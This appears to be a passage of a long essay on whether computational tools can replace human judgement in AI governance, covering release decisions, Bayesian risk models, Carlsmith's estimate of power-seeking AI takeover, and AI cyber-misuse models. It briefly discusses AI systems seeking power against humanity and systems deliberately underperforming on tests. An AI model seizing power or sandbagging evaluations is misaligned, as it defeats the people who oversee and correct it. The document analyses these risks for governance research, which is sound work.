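# Can computational tools replace human judgement in AI governance?

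## What counts as replacing judgement, and what as supporting it

AI governance consists of the rules, institutions and company decisions that determine how people develop, release and use artificial intelligence. Some of it is law, such as California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's AI Act. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) explains how the company's safety practices line up with the California act and with the code of practice under the EU act. Much of the rest happens inside companies, where managers decide whether a system is ready for the public.

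One example is the question of whether a company may release a new frontier model, one of the most capable AI systems of its day. On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, announced that it would hold one back for six weeks. According to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026), the reason was the model's misuse classifiers, the programs that screen for attempts to use a model for harm. Amodei wrote that they "were not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". The company also restricted its own employees' use of the model, and Amodei said the delay could be extended if progress by January was unsatisfactory. Six days before the announcement, Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported on staff at Anthropic and OpenAI who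 doubted that some unreleased models were fit to release.

People facing such a decision can use roughly three kinds of computational tools. The first is a formal risk model, which calculates how likely or how large a harm is from a set of events and their probabilities. It is often a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables joined by arrows, with a table of probabilities for each variable given the ones that point to it. For a release, the variables might be whether the model can plan a break-in to a computer network, whether the classifier misses the request, and whether the attacker succeeds. The second kind, computed metrics with thresholds, is simpler. When a test score reaches a set level, some action is required. A capability threshold, for instance, is a level of AI ability that triggers further assessment or safeguards. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison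 of company policies, lists nine that contain capability thresholds and singles out two developers, xAI and Magic, for relying heavily on quantitative benchmarks. The third kind is AI systems that forecast or advise. An official might ask a language model for the probability that criminals will use the new system in a major attack within a year, or for a memo on whether to release it.

### Four tasks

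Judgement is the part of a decision that no stated procedure determines. In the release case, it involves four tasks, which differ enough that a tool could be excellent at one and useless at another.

Someone has to decide which question to ask. Anthropic answered two, one about the public and one about its own staff. It might instead have asked whether to sell the model to a few vetted customers, or whether releasing it would add any danger if a rival was about to launch something similar. Different evidence is relevant to each question, and a tool built for one may be no help with the others.

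Some facts have to be estimated without a settled formula. Engineers can count how many test attacks the classifiers stop, but that count helps only a little in estimating how many attackers there will be, how inventive they will be, and how much they will gain over what they could already do with older software.

Someone has to weigh competing values even when everyone agrees on the estimates. Six weeks without the model is a loss to the hospital or security team that would have used it, and someone has to weigh that loss against a lower chance of a serious break-in. *Modeling Through* (Calo, 2022) gives the example of a designer who wants a bridge to be safe, durable, handsome and cheap. Software can find the Pareto optimal designs, where no quality can improve without making another worse. There are usually many such designs, so the designer still has to choose one, and that choice favours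 one quality over the rest.

Finally, a person or body makes the decision and has to answer for it. Amodei published his reasons under his own name, and if the model does harm in February, legislators and reporters know whom to ask. Unlike the other three tasks, this one does not depend mainly on skill, and even a brilliant adviser who cannot be sued, dismissed or voted out has not performed it.

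Defining judgement as whatever procedures leave open makes it true by definition that tools cannot replace judgement, because any work a tool takes over stops counting as judgement. The claim is substantive only if it means that the four tasks in a governance decision cannot all be done well without a person's judgement.

### Substitution, augmentation and the automatic signature

A tool replaces human judgement when its output settles the decision and nobody is both able and entitled to decide otherwise. It supports judgement when its output is one input among others and a person can, and sometimes does, decide against it.

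Anthropic's delay is an example of augmentation. Measurements may have informed the finding that the classifiers fell short, but people at the company chose the standard, and Amodei's condition for January was whether "we are not satisfied" with progress, not a numerical threshold. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* describes a similar arrangement, in which an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the result. Tools can inform the advisory group without determining the decision.

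Suppose a company's board resolves that the model will ship on the day its classifiers stop 999 of 1,000 test attacks, and that no officer may intervene. On the day of release, the test result replaces human judgement. But people used their judgement earlier, when they chose the test, the figure and the ban on intervening. Anyone who claims that a tool has replaced judgement therefore has to specify when. Fixing a rule in advance may be sensible because it lets people decide calmly, or it may bind the company to a test that attackers have since learned to beat.

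An officer who signs whatever the tool recommends is hard to classify. She is allowed to refuse but never has. Since she never decides against the tool, this is not yet augmentation. It is substitution if she is not able to decide against the tool, and being able takes more than permission. She also needs time to read the evidence, enough knowledge to form her own view, and a job she won't lose by refusing. Without these, the tool has in effect replaced her judgement.

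If she has all of them and still always agrees, her record can't show whether the tool is supporting her judgement or replacing it, because her signature on a sound recommendation looks the same whether or not she read it. To find out, somebody has to check how she responds to bad recommendations, using cases in which the tool erred or planting a few. Human involvement doesn't guarantee that such errors are caught. Calo recalls a case from 1988 in which an anti-aircraft system identified a commercial jet as an enemy fighter and a soldier fired on it, killing civilians.

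In *AI for Governance Belongs in Mechanism, Not Policy* (2020), the computer scientist Bryan Ford draws a drastic conclusion from this weakness. He would allow AI to do low-level work such as measuring a car's speed, but would bar it even from recommending which drivers the police should stop. Ford argues that people given a recommendation and a button will press the button, because the machine is usually right and can be blamed when it is wrong. Supporting human judgement then turns into replacing it, and keeping a "human in the loop" reduces the human to "a cog in the machine". Ford is right about the temptation, but how often people give in to it is an empirical question, and the answer probably depends on the setting. A leadership team with six weeks to decide and several dissenting colleagues is better placed to refuse a recommendation than an operator with seconds to decide.

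Calo instead argues that simple automated software "substitutes algorithmic for human judgment" because no person reviews the decision before it takes effect, while sophisticated models that inform a human decision enhance judgement. His example of substitution is a state benefits system that cut a disabled man's home care on the ground that he no longer had foot problems, when in fact he had lost the foot. A human reviewer would very likely have caught that error. But review is not enough to show that a tool supports judgement, because the reviewer may have no power to change the outcome.

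### Where the question comes from

Lindblom (1959) described a version of this dispute that predates AI governance. In *The science of "muddling" through*, he imagined an official setting inflation policy. The official could rank every relevant value, decide how much of each is worth how much of every other, list all possible policies, and compare them to find the one that attains the most value overall. Or he could aim to keep prices level, consider one or two other goals such as full employment, and ignore the rest. Lindblom called the first approach the "root" method and the second, in which the official corrects course as problems appear, the "branch" method. Lindblom thought that for all but fairly simple problems, the root method demands "intellectual capacities and sources of information that men simply do not possess".

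Read that way, the obstacle is a shortage of computing power and data, and both have become far more plentiful since 1959. But Lindblom had another objection that faster machines do not address. *"Muddling Through"?*, a University of Utah teaching summary of the article, explains that the root method requires people to clarify their values before they analyse the options, whereas in the branch method they do the two together. Officials often discover what they care about by comparing two concrete policies. They may also agree on a policy while disagreeing about the goal it serves. If decisions are really made this way, nobody can simply write down the values and have a machine work out the answer. The four tasks are also hard to separate in practice, because a new estimate can change the question, and a new question can change what seems worth protecting.

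Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, asked which tasks computers should be given, rather than which they can do. In 1966 he had created ELIZA, an early chatbot, and he was disturbed by how readily its users credited it with intelligence. *Judging Computation* (Berry, 2024) quotes the central passage of his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*. Weizenbaum conceded there that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgements, and that some of these may even be correct, but argued that "they ought not be given such tasks". In April 1976 he replied to a hostile review by John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research. The reply, *A Response to John McCarthy* (Weizenbaum, 1976), repeats that he sees no way to put a limit on the intelligence a computer could attain. He argued that a machine's knowledge comes from a different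 kind of life, which leaves its intelligence alien to some human affairs however powerful it becomes.

Weizenbaum had two reasons for withholding some tasks from computers, and better technology could overturn only the first. The first was that nobody had found a way to make computers wise, so "we ought not now to give computers tasks that demand wisdom". The word "now" limits this claim to the technology of 1976. The second was that machines reach even their correct decisions on grounds that no human being should accept, which he held to be true "always and necessarily". McCarthy, as Weizenbaum reports him, could see no objection to psychotherapy by machine if it cured people. Weizenbaum replied that lobotomy also "cures" certain disorders. They disagreed about whether good results are enough. Someone who thinks they are will want to see the machine's record, but that record won't persuade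 anyone who thinks a patient or citizen is owed a decision by another person.

Calo, a professor of law, revisits Lindblom's question in light of modern computing. He argues that policymakers who could model a rule's effects in advance have less excuse for waiting until it hurts someone, and that there is "danger in hewing to the status quo". But he also lists six hazards: loss of privacy, models that break down as conditions change, bias inherited from data, excessive trust in automated results, hidden value choices, and a government that attends only to what it can measure. The hidden value choices are the most instructive about framing. The designer of the city-building game SimCity drew on a theory by the engineer Jay Forrester in which government help for the poor backfires. Readers of Forrester's book could see that assumption and dispute it, while players of the game just found that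 certain policies made their cities thrive.

Calo ends his discussion of automation bias, the tendency to accept a tool's output without enough checking, by calling models "an aid to decision-making, not a substitute for expert judgment". Overtrust is a good reason for care, but it does not show that the expert would have done better than the model. Others have since reached the same conclusion for different reasons. Pérez-Ortiz (2024), in *From Prediction to Foresight*, wants AI to complement policymakers' judgement rather than replace it, because policy involves choosing among possible futures as well as predicting the likely one. Researchers who automate AI risk modelling, with software that turns written arguments into Bayesian networks, also say they do not want to replace judgement. They offer their models as a common language that experts can use to find where they disagree.

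### The argument in numbered form

With the terms fixed, the case against substitution is short.

1. A governance decision needs all four tasks: framing the question, estimating the facts, weighing values, and taking a decision that someone must answer for.
2. Computational tools can reliably supply at most some of these tasks.
3. Therefore computational tools cannot replace judgement as a whole in a governance decision.

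The conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because it would hold even if tools took over every estimate, so long as they could not do one of the other tasks. It also doesn't show that people do the remaining tasks well. A committee may frame the question badly or weigh values according to the mood of the meeting. If "reliably" sets a standard that no committee meets either, premise 2 is no reason to prefer the committee. A fair test compares a tool with the people who would otherwise do the same task, with the same time and information.

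Premise 2 also combines two kinds of claim. The claim that tools "cannot supply" estimation is about performance, and evidence can refute it. The claim that they cannot answer for a decision is largely about standing, like the one Weizenbaum made, because the law and the public do not currently treat software as something that can owe them an explanation. Framing and the weighing of values do not fit neatly into either kind, and most of the serious disagreement is about them.

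This argument is often accompanied by a separate claim, that even perfect tools would leave in place the incentives and psychological obstacles that lead to bad decisions. Either could be true without the other. Even if a model gave the exact probability that a release would cause a catastrophe, a company that expected its rival to launch next month would still have a motive to go first. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's revised safety framework would let the company consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a competitor had already released a similar one, and measuring that risk more accurately would not change the competitor's plans. Managers might also distrust the probability because they had once seen the tool err. Such distrust matters mainly when tools augment human judgement. If a tool fully replaces that judgement, a sceptical manager cannot overrule its output, and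 her scepticism can affect only the company's decisions about whether to adopt the tool and whether to keep it.

Much of the older case against substitution was about fixed formulas, or systems that learn to repeat past decisions, and it does not automatically apply to AI systems that can propose a different question, draft the options and answer objections. Ford, for example, objects that a trained system is opaque, absorbs the biases of its data, treats the past as a guide to what is right, and rules over people without being accountable to them. A system that can argue for an option nobody has tried is less clearly bound by precedent. It can also give reasons that people can contest, though these may not be the reasons that produced its answer. Bias has to be tested case by case. The accountability objection does not depend on how the system works, so it would apply in full even to a machine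 that framed every question better than a minister.

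## Formal risk models and the judgement built into them

Estimating the facts looks like the easiest of the four tasks in a governance decision to give to a machine, and a formal risk model is the most explicit way to do it. Once its builders have chosen the events and their probabilities, the rest is arithmetic. Anyone who accepts the inputs and the structure therefore has to accept the answer, and most disputes are about the inputs.

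### Six premises and a product

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Joe Carlsmith, an analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated the probability that AI systems will permanently take power from humanity by 2070. He broke the question into six premises and gave each a probability on the assumption that all the earlier ones hold:

1. People become able, at a bearable cost, to build highly capable AI systems that make plans and understand their own position in the world: 65%.
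2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy such systems: 80%.
3. Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that sometimes do but still look attractive to deploy: 40%.
4. Some deployed systems do seek power in this way and cause more than a trillion dollars of damage: 65%.
5. Their power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost control: 40%.
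6. That loss of control is an existential catastrophe, one that destroys most of humanity's long-term potential: 95%.

The total is 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or about 5%. Multiplying is valid even if the premises are related, because Carlsmith's figures are conditional probabilities. The probability that two things both happen is the probability of the first times the probability of the second given the first.

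According to *Power-seeking AI and existential risk*, a summary of the report, Carlsmith raised his total to more than 10% a year later. Changing one input is enough to produce a revision of that size, since raising the probability of the third premise from 40% to 80% doubles the product to 10.3%.

The total can fall just as easily. The forecasting company Good Judgment asked superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting world events, to give their own probabilities for the premises. Carlsmith (2023) compared the results with his own in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. The superforecasters gave higher probabilities than he did to the first three premises (80%, 90% and 58%) and much lower ones to the last three (25%, 5% and 40%). Replacing his 40% for the fifth premise with their 5% cuts his total from 5.1% to 0.6%.

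Premise 6, that a world run by power-seeking machines would be a catastrophe, differs from the others because it depends partly on what makes a future good, as well as on what the machines would do. Carlsmith calls it substantially a matter of philosophy and ethics. He gave it a probability of 95%, while the superforecasters gave it 40%. Using their figure and keeping his others would lower his total from 5% to 2.2%. A reader who accepts the 5% as a forecast about technology is therefore also accepting a view about value, which the calculation includes as a probability.

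### Networks, and software that draws them

A chain works when events follow one another in a line. Harms often have several causes that affect each other, and for those modellers use a Bayesian network. If a variable's parents are those whose arrows point to it, the probability of any complete state of affairs is the product of the matching entries in the variables' tables:

P(X₁, …, Xₙ) = P(X₁ | parents of X₁) × … × P(Xₙ | parents of Xₙ)

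*Context and Theoretical Foundations*, a chapter of a master's thesis by Valentin Meyer, contains a textbook example. Rain and a sprinkler can both wet the grass, and rain also affects whether the sprinkler runs. It rains on 20% of days. The grass is wet 80% of the time after rain alone, 90% after the sprinkler alone, 99% after both and 1% after neither. If we assume, to complete the tables, that the owner runs the sprinkler on 40% of dry days and 1% of rainy ones, the grass is wet on 45% of days, and it has rained on 35% of those. Someone who finds wet grass should raise her probability of rain from 20% to 35%. A network allows this reasoning from effects back to causes, which a simple product does not.

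A modeller who didn't know that the owner checks the weather might leave out the arrow from rain to sprinkler. The sprinkler would still run on 32% of days overall, but the probability of rain given wet grass would change to 42%. This change comes entirely from the diagram, and the modeller could not have learned from the mathematics of networks that the arrow belonged there.

The MTAIR project (Modeling Transformative AI Risks) built a model of this kind by hand. It used Carlsmith's chain as its "inside view", an estimate based on how the harm would come about, and combined it with "outside view" estimates, based on general considerations such as how comparable technologies have turned out. Someone has to decide how much weight each view gets. If the inside view gives 5% and the outside view 1%, the combined estimate is 4.2% when the inside view gets 80% of the weight and 1.8% when it gets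 20%.

Building such models by hand is slow. *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks* (Meyer, 2025) presents AMTAIR, a prototype that uses a language model to automate much of the process. The language model first extracts the claims in a text and identifies which claims bear on which others. A person can check this structure before the language model returns to the text to extract the probabilities. The output is a Bayesian network that a user can explore and alter.

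In the thesis's *Discussion* chapter, Meyer gives an example of how the software can fail. A sentence concedes that current methods might align AI with human aims, but adds that economic pressure makes technical solutions insufficient. A human reader sees that the pressure threatens the solution, but the software may record two separate claims without linking them. Meyer replies that people rarely map such arguments at all, and that a failed extraction often exposes an ambiguity human readers had missed. His reply is fair, but it only supports using the software for a first draft, with somebody who knows the subject reading the result.

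Meyer ran AMTAIR on the sprinkler example and on Carlsmith's report, and compared its output with versions that people had extracted by hand. This comparison can show whether the network matches the text, but not whether the text is right about AI. Meyer only proposes adversarial testing with contradictory, circular or deceptive texts, and derives the likely weaknesses from theory. He leaves for future work any empirical test of whether shared models help people coordinate.

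Meyer's account of Carlsmith's argument, which he takes from MTAIR, lists probabilities that differ from Carlsmith's own: 0.80, 0.95, 0.40, 0.65, 0.50 and 0.65. They multiply to 6.4%, though the chapter puts the total at about 5%. An argument can evidently change as it passes from one formal version to the next. But because this one is written in numbers, readers can find the mismatch in the total with a calculator, which they couldn't do if the chapter only described the risks as "serious" and "substantial".

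Most texts use words instead of figures, and converting the words into figures creates false precision, an exactness that the evidence doesn't support. Suppose an author calls each of five necessary steps "likely". If "likely" means 70%, the probability that all five happen is 17%. If it means 90%, the probability is 59%. Meyer recommends using a range, stating the assumptions behind the result, and testing which inputs matter, since for many decisions it is enough to know whether a probability is nearer 0.1 or 0.9. He also points out that an expert who says "highly likely" is already reasoning with a probability, only a vague one. This is a good argument for writing numbers down, but a weaker one for giving a minister a single figure after the range has been lost in summarising the report.

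### Six steps and the choices in them

Carlsmith and Meyer start from a particular argument, whereas a team at SaferAI has tried to write down a general procedure, modelled on practice in industries such as nuclear power. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out the procedure in six steps. A companion report, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), applies them to nine kinds of cyberattack.

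The main calculation in each model finds the expected yearly damage by multiplying the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. If 100 groups each made 20 attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeeded and each success cost a million dollars, the expected damage would be 100 million dollars a year. The team estimates the four quantities first for a world without useful AI and then for attackers with AI of a given ability. People make choices at all six steps.

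| Step | What the team had to choose in the cyber models |
|---|---|
| 1. Select scenarios | Which combinations of attacker, target and method to model, and in what unit to count harm |
| 2. Break each scenario into parts | Which stages of an attack are necessary, and when to stop splitting them |
| 3. Estimate the risk without AI | Which incident reports and statistics to trust |
| 4. Pick indicators of AI ability | Which test scores to use as evidence for each part |
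| 5. Estimate what AI adds | Whom to ask, and how to put the question |
| 6. Combine the estimates | What shape of distribution to fit, how to weight the experts, and what to do about routes nobody modelled |

In step 1, the team decides what counts as the risk. The categories in the method paper allow 560 combinations, far too many to model, so the team kept those that are realistic, historically common and likely to change with AI. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that this favours familiar attacks over new ones, such as an AI agent spreading AI-written worms through autonomous vehicles, but they think the bias is tolerable over twelve months. In the cyber study, the team also measured harm only in dollars, "for simplicity", although they note that attacks on infrastructure can kill people. A regulator who cares most about hospitals would have chosen another measure of harm and perhaps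 other scenarios.

Step 3 includes a small test of expert review. The team secretly altered three of the twelve probabilities in a model, along with the reasons for them, and sent it to a cybersecurity expert, who objected to all three. This is some evidence that careful readers catch planted errors, though the test covered only one reader and errors of this size. It provides no evidence that the nine unaltered probabilities were right.

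At step 4, the team examined more than twenty sets of cybersecurity tests and chose two, Cybench and BountyBench. Cybench consists of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench of 40 real software flaws that an AI system has to find, exploit or repair. Neither covers social engineering, which means tricking a person into handing over a password or a payment. For those parts of an attack, the estimators had to infer an AI system's skill at deceiving people from its skill at breaking software.

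Step 5 takes the most labour. Each expert considers a test task and estimates how likely the attacker is to succeed at a given stage if that task is the hardest the AI can reliably solve. They give a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and say how confident they are that the truth lies within that range. After a discussion, everyone estimates again. The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. They covered one of the nine scenarios, ransomware attacks on small firms. Language models in the role of experts supplied the estimates for the other eight.

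Some findings can come from the arithmetic at step 6. For two scenarios, espionage by the most capable states and ransomware against large firms, the cyber models gave a lower risk with the AI of late 2025 than without it. Part of the reason was that the language models' output described such tools as a hindrance to skilled attackers. But the ranges they produced were also narrower than those in the baseline, and cutting off a long tail lowers an average. Suppose an attack usually costs its victim one million dollars but has a one-in-ten chance of costing 50 million. The average is 5.9 million. An estimator who then puts the loss with AI at about two million has doubled the typical loss but cut the average by two thirds.

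Murray and colleagues do not currently recommend using the exact numbers for decisions. They offer the models as a way for experts to find where they disagree, and the models can help with this even if every total is wrong. Someone who thinks the figure for the number of attackers is too low can change it alone and see whether the conclusion still holds.

### What independence does to the answer

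Suppose an attack has five steps and each succeeds 30% of the time. If the steps are independent, meaning success at one doesn't affect the others, the attack succeeds 0.3⁵, or 0.24%, of the time. If they are fully dependent, meaning an attacker who succeeds at one succeeds at all, it succeeds 30% of the time. The assumption about dependence changes the answer by a factor of more than 120, even though the five inputs are the same.

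Real attacks fall somewhere between these two cases. Suppose 30% of attackers are experts who succeed at each step 90% of the time, while the rest succeed about 4% of the time. The average success rate at each step is still 30%, but about 18% of attacks now succeed overall, and experts carry out nearly all of those. A modeller who had only the five averages could not work this out.

Assuming independence can also make a risk look larger. If an attacker has three ways in, each with a 30% chance of working, and needs only one, independence gives a 66% chance that at least one works. If the same defence blocks all three, the true figure may be close to 30%. Assuming independence therefore understates risk along a chain and overstates it across alternatives, so a model that contains both may err in either direction.

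Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, report on a workshop of 22 experts and conclude that most current models assume that their inputs are independent and that this assumption is "rarely justified". For example, an AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping it escape detection. Modelling these connections takes a lot of work, because five inputs have ten pairs between them and ten inputs have 45, and each pair may need an estimate that nobody has good grounds for. Past some point the added guesses do more harm than leaving the connections out, and modellers have to use their judgement to decide where that point is.

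The SaferAI team accounts for some of the connections between its estimates. Its experts estimate each stage on the assumption that the attacker has got through the previous one and has an AI of a given ability, so multiplying the estimates along the chain is valid. Other connections are missing from the models, including the effect of the success rate on the number of attackers. A higher chance of success ought to attract more of them. If AI doubled the success rate and the better odds then doubled the number of attackers, the risk would rise fourfold, but a model without that link would show only the first doubling unless the experts had allowed for the second in their estimates.

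All nine models also assume that test scores are accurate. Scores can understate what a system can do, either because the testers didn't try hard enough or because the system deliberately performed badly. Such an error would lower every estimate at once. Murray and colleagues expect that if they modelled this possibility explicitly, its probability would dominate every other input.

### Splitting the question or asking it whole

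All these models depend on decomposition, which means breaking a question into smaller ones. Experts may do better if asked directly for the final figure instead.

Critics of long chains of conditional probabilities warn of the "multi-stage fallacy". People asked for six such probabilities tend not to fully imagine a world in which the earlier premises have come true, and they tend to avoid figures close to 100%. Multiplying the probabilities compounds the errors, so somebody who gives 80% six times where 95% would be right gets 26% instead of 74%.

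The framing also affects the result. Carlsmith asks what has to happen for a catastrophe to occur, but one could equally ask what has to go right to avoid it. If safety needs five things, each with an 80% probability given the ones before it, the chance of getting all five is 33%, and catastrophe looks more likely than not.

When asked directly for the probability that all six premises are true, the superforecasters gave 1%, but multiplying their median answers to the separate premises gives about 0.2%. This fivefold gap seems to support the critics, though some of it may come from multiplying medians rather than from any fallacy. The product of the medians can differ from the median of each person's own product. Suppose three people judge two premises and answer 90% and 20%, 20% and 90%, and 20% and 20%. The median for each premise is 20%, so the product of the medians is 4%, but the median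 of the three people's own products is 18%.

Murray and colleagues see drawbacks both in asking experts one broad question and in splitting it into smaller ones. An expert asked whether a state's hackers will break into a network can draw on everything she knows about past break-ins, including methods she could not list. Splitting the question makes her consider particular routes and leave out others. Two experts may also picture different routes when they answer the smaller questions, so that their combined answers describe an attack that could not take place. But narrow questions are easier to answer, can match a particular test, and help identify which stage limits the attacker. The team's rule is to stop splitting once the choice of parts introduces more error than it removes, and someone has to judge intuitively when that happens.

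Carlsmith replied to the critics, in a comment on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, that leaving a claim whole can hide how many things must all be true for it to hold. He also added an appendix that restates the argument with fewer premises and in both positive and negative form. That seems the right response. If an expert's direct and decomposed estimates agree, neither method is obviously distorting the answer. An expert whose estimates differ by a factor of five has found an inconsistency in her views and can look for its source. The comparison can't show which estimate is closer to the truth, and for catastrophic AI risk nobody has the outcomes that would settle it.

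### Models that nobody can check against outcomes

An insurer can check a model of flood damage against records of past floods. No such records exist for catastrophic risks from AI, because the catastrophes have not happened. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model cannot be shown to be valid without testing it against outcomes, but the model is meant to prevent the outcomes that would test it.

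Parts of a model are easier to test than the whole. In an uplift study, researchers give novices a hacking task and compare those who have AI help with those who don't. Modellers could publish a prediction of the difference beforehand and see how close they came. They could also look for large effects in crime statistics. One of the SaferAI models implies that ransomware attacks per attacker will rise substantially once AI systems can solve everything in BountyBench, and a rise of that size would be large enough for security firms to notice. It would still be hard to attribute the rise to AI, because AI systems, defences and criminal habits are all changing at once, and within a few years there may be no attackers left who work without AI for comparison.

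Modellers can also test whether a model's results are stable by varying an input or by giving the same question to two groups of experts. Stable results show that the model is coherent, but two methods can agree and both be wrong.

Researchers in other fields met this problem long ago. In a 1994 article in *Science*, Naomi Oreskes, Kristin Shrader-Frechette and Kenneth Belitz argued that nobody can verify a numerical model of a natural system, such as the flow of groundwater beneath a waste site, because the system is open to influences that the model leaves out. Different models can also fit the same observations equally well, and a model may fit them only because two of its errors cancel. They concluded that observations can support a model but never prove it, and that models are best used to guide further study.

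That standard is very strict, and engineers rely every day on models that fail it. *Escape from Model-Land* (2019), by Erica Thompson and Leonard Smith, uses "model-land" to mean the imaginary place where a model's assumptions are true. It draws a more useful distinction, between forecasts that can be regularly checked against outcomes and those that cannot. Weather forecasters can compare yesterday's forecast with what happened, but nobody can do that for a forecast of the climate in 2100, so experts have to judge how closely the model resembles the world. Estimates of AI catastrophe depend on the same kind of judgement. Some estimates of AI-assisted fraud may come to be checked against outcomes, because cases are plentiful.

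The economist Robert Pindyck more harshly criticised the models that governments use to price carbon emissions, arguing in *Climate Change Policy: What Do the Models Tell Us?* (2013) that modellers choose crucial inputs more or less arbitrarily. These inputs include the discount rate, which sets how much a future loss counts today, and the function that converts a rise in temperature into lost income, which has little theory or data behind it at high temperatures. Different choices can justify almost any carbon price, while the formal model makes the result look scientific. AI risk models are open to the same criticism where they convert a test score into an estimate of real damage. The SaferAI models differ in an important way, because they present that step as expert opinion and report the range of disagreement.

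### Who chooses the model

These difficulties lead to a general argument against replacing human judgement with models. Before a risk model can be used, someone has to choose it over the alternatives. A second model could formalise that choice by scoring the candidates on fit to data, simplicity and coverage, but someone has to choose the scoring model and decide how much weight to give simplicity. A third model could settle those questions, but the choice of that model would also need justifying. This chain has to end somewhere, so at some point someone accepts a model without a formal justification.

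Jackson and colleagues list fault trees, event trees, Bayesian networks and several other structures for modelling AI risk, and find no consensus on which suits which risk. They also argue that different questions need different models. A model for showing whether a risk exceeds a limit should be clear near that limit, while one for comparing safeguards should represent how they work. Someone therefore has to decide which question to answer before choosing a model.

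The regress applies to unaided judgement as well as to formal models, so it is not by itself a reason to prefer judgement. An official who sets the models aside and trusts her experience is also using a model, but an unstated one that nothing certifies. She may assume that the next attack will resemble the last, or treat two warnings as independent when both came from the same consultant. A written model has the advantage that critics can see its assumptions, change one and recompute the result. The list of faults in the SaferAI models is long mainly because SaferAI published enough detail for others to compile it.

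The regress argument also does not show that a person has to make the final choice, only that formal models cannot make the whole decision. An AI system could build candidate models, discard those that fit past incidents badly and settle on one. If no written rule determined that choice, the system would in that sense have exercised judgement, and no human would have. There may be other reasons to want a person to make the final choice. One is that an AI system choosing among models of AI risk is assessing systems much like itself.

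The regress is also much less of a problem where outcomes are plentiful. People can choose the weather model that has been right more often without a theory of model choice, though this still assumes that next year will resemble this one. For rare catastrophes, there is no track record for comparing models.

### Deciding without trusting one model

Keeping several models can reduce the dependence on a single choice. Jackson and colleagues favour this approach, and workshop participants moved towards the view that the field should expect many models. If models with different assumptions produce similar results, confidence in those results can rise, while a difference between them points to the assumption that matters. Models may also support the same decision despite giving different estimates of the risk. For example, one model could put yearly damage at 10 million dollars and another at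 a billion, yet both could rank the same three safeguards in the same order.

Weather forecasters combine models by weighting each one according to its past skill. Without outcomes to compare predictions against, skill can't be measured, so people have to set the weights by judgement. Agreement between models is also weak evidence when they are built from the same sources. If ten teams all use the same two sets of test tasks and consult the same few experts, their models provide closer to two or three independent estimates than ten.

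Sensitivity analysis varies a model's inputs to see which ones change the result, so it can show that a dispute over an input doesn't matter. But it can't test an input that the model lacks. In the SaferAI models, for example, the probability that an attack succeeds by a route nobody thought of is zero, because the team omitted that term for simplicity. Someone also has to estimate the range over which each input varies.

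A more radical approach changes the question. Under deep uncertainty, where people cannot agree on the right model or on the probabilities to put into it, analysts can look for a policy that does tolerably under many models instead of the best policy under one. Robert Lempert and colleagues at the research organisation RAND developed this idea in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). Suppose a company is deciding on the release of a new AI model. In one risk model its safeguards hold, and in the other attackers defeat them. The losses, in arbitrary units, might be these:

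| Policy | Safeguards hold | Attackers defeat them | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release to everyone | 0 | 100 | 90 |
| Release to vetted customers | 2 | 15 | 5 |
| Hold back | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Regret is how much worse a policy does than the best one available in the same column. Release to vetted customers is not the best policy in either column, but its largest regret is the smallest of the three. It also has the lowest expected loss if the probability that attackers defeat the safeguards is between about 2% and 62%. Two managers who put that probability at 5% and 50% don't need to settle their disagreement, since both should choose vetted release. This is perhaps the best answer to the charge of false precision, because choosing a policy here doesn't require a precise probability.

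Somebody still had to supply the losses and choose which policies and models to include. If a third risk model is added in which a vetted customer leaks the system, with losses of 100 for full release, 60 for vetted release and 10 for holding back, the largest regret of vetted release rises from 5 to 50, and holding back becomes the cautious choice. Established industries have some rules that do not depend on such inputs. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, and found that all five combine probability estimates with fixed guarantees against certain unacceptable events. They would like the same for AI, but builders of current systems cannot yet offer such guarantees, because nobody designs the inner workings of these systems part by part. Touzet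 and colleagues also leave policymakers to decide how much risk to tolerate.

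## Estimation: when tools beat experts and when nobody can tell

Analysts need numbers for any risk model, and they usually get them from experts. Psychologists have compared experts with simple formulas since the 1950s, and the experts have mostly done worse. Those results are the strongest argument for letting tools take over estimation.

### Formulas against professionals

In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies in which professionals and formulas predicted the same outcomes, such as whether a prisoner would break parole. The professionals combined the evidence in their heads, while the formulas combined it by a fixed rule. In nearly every study the formula was at least as accurate.

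William Grove and colleagues covered 136 such studies in a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of earlier research, published in 2000. Formulas did clearly better in 63 of them, professionals did clearly better in eight, and the other 65 came out about even. On average the formulas were about 10% more accurate, which is a modest advantage. Experience didn't help the professionals much, and they did relatively worse when their evidence included an interview. Even a tie is enough to justify substitution if the formula is cheaper and faster, as it almost always is.

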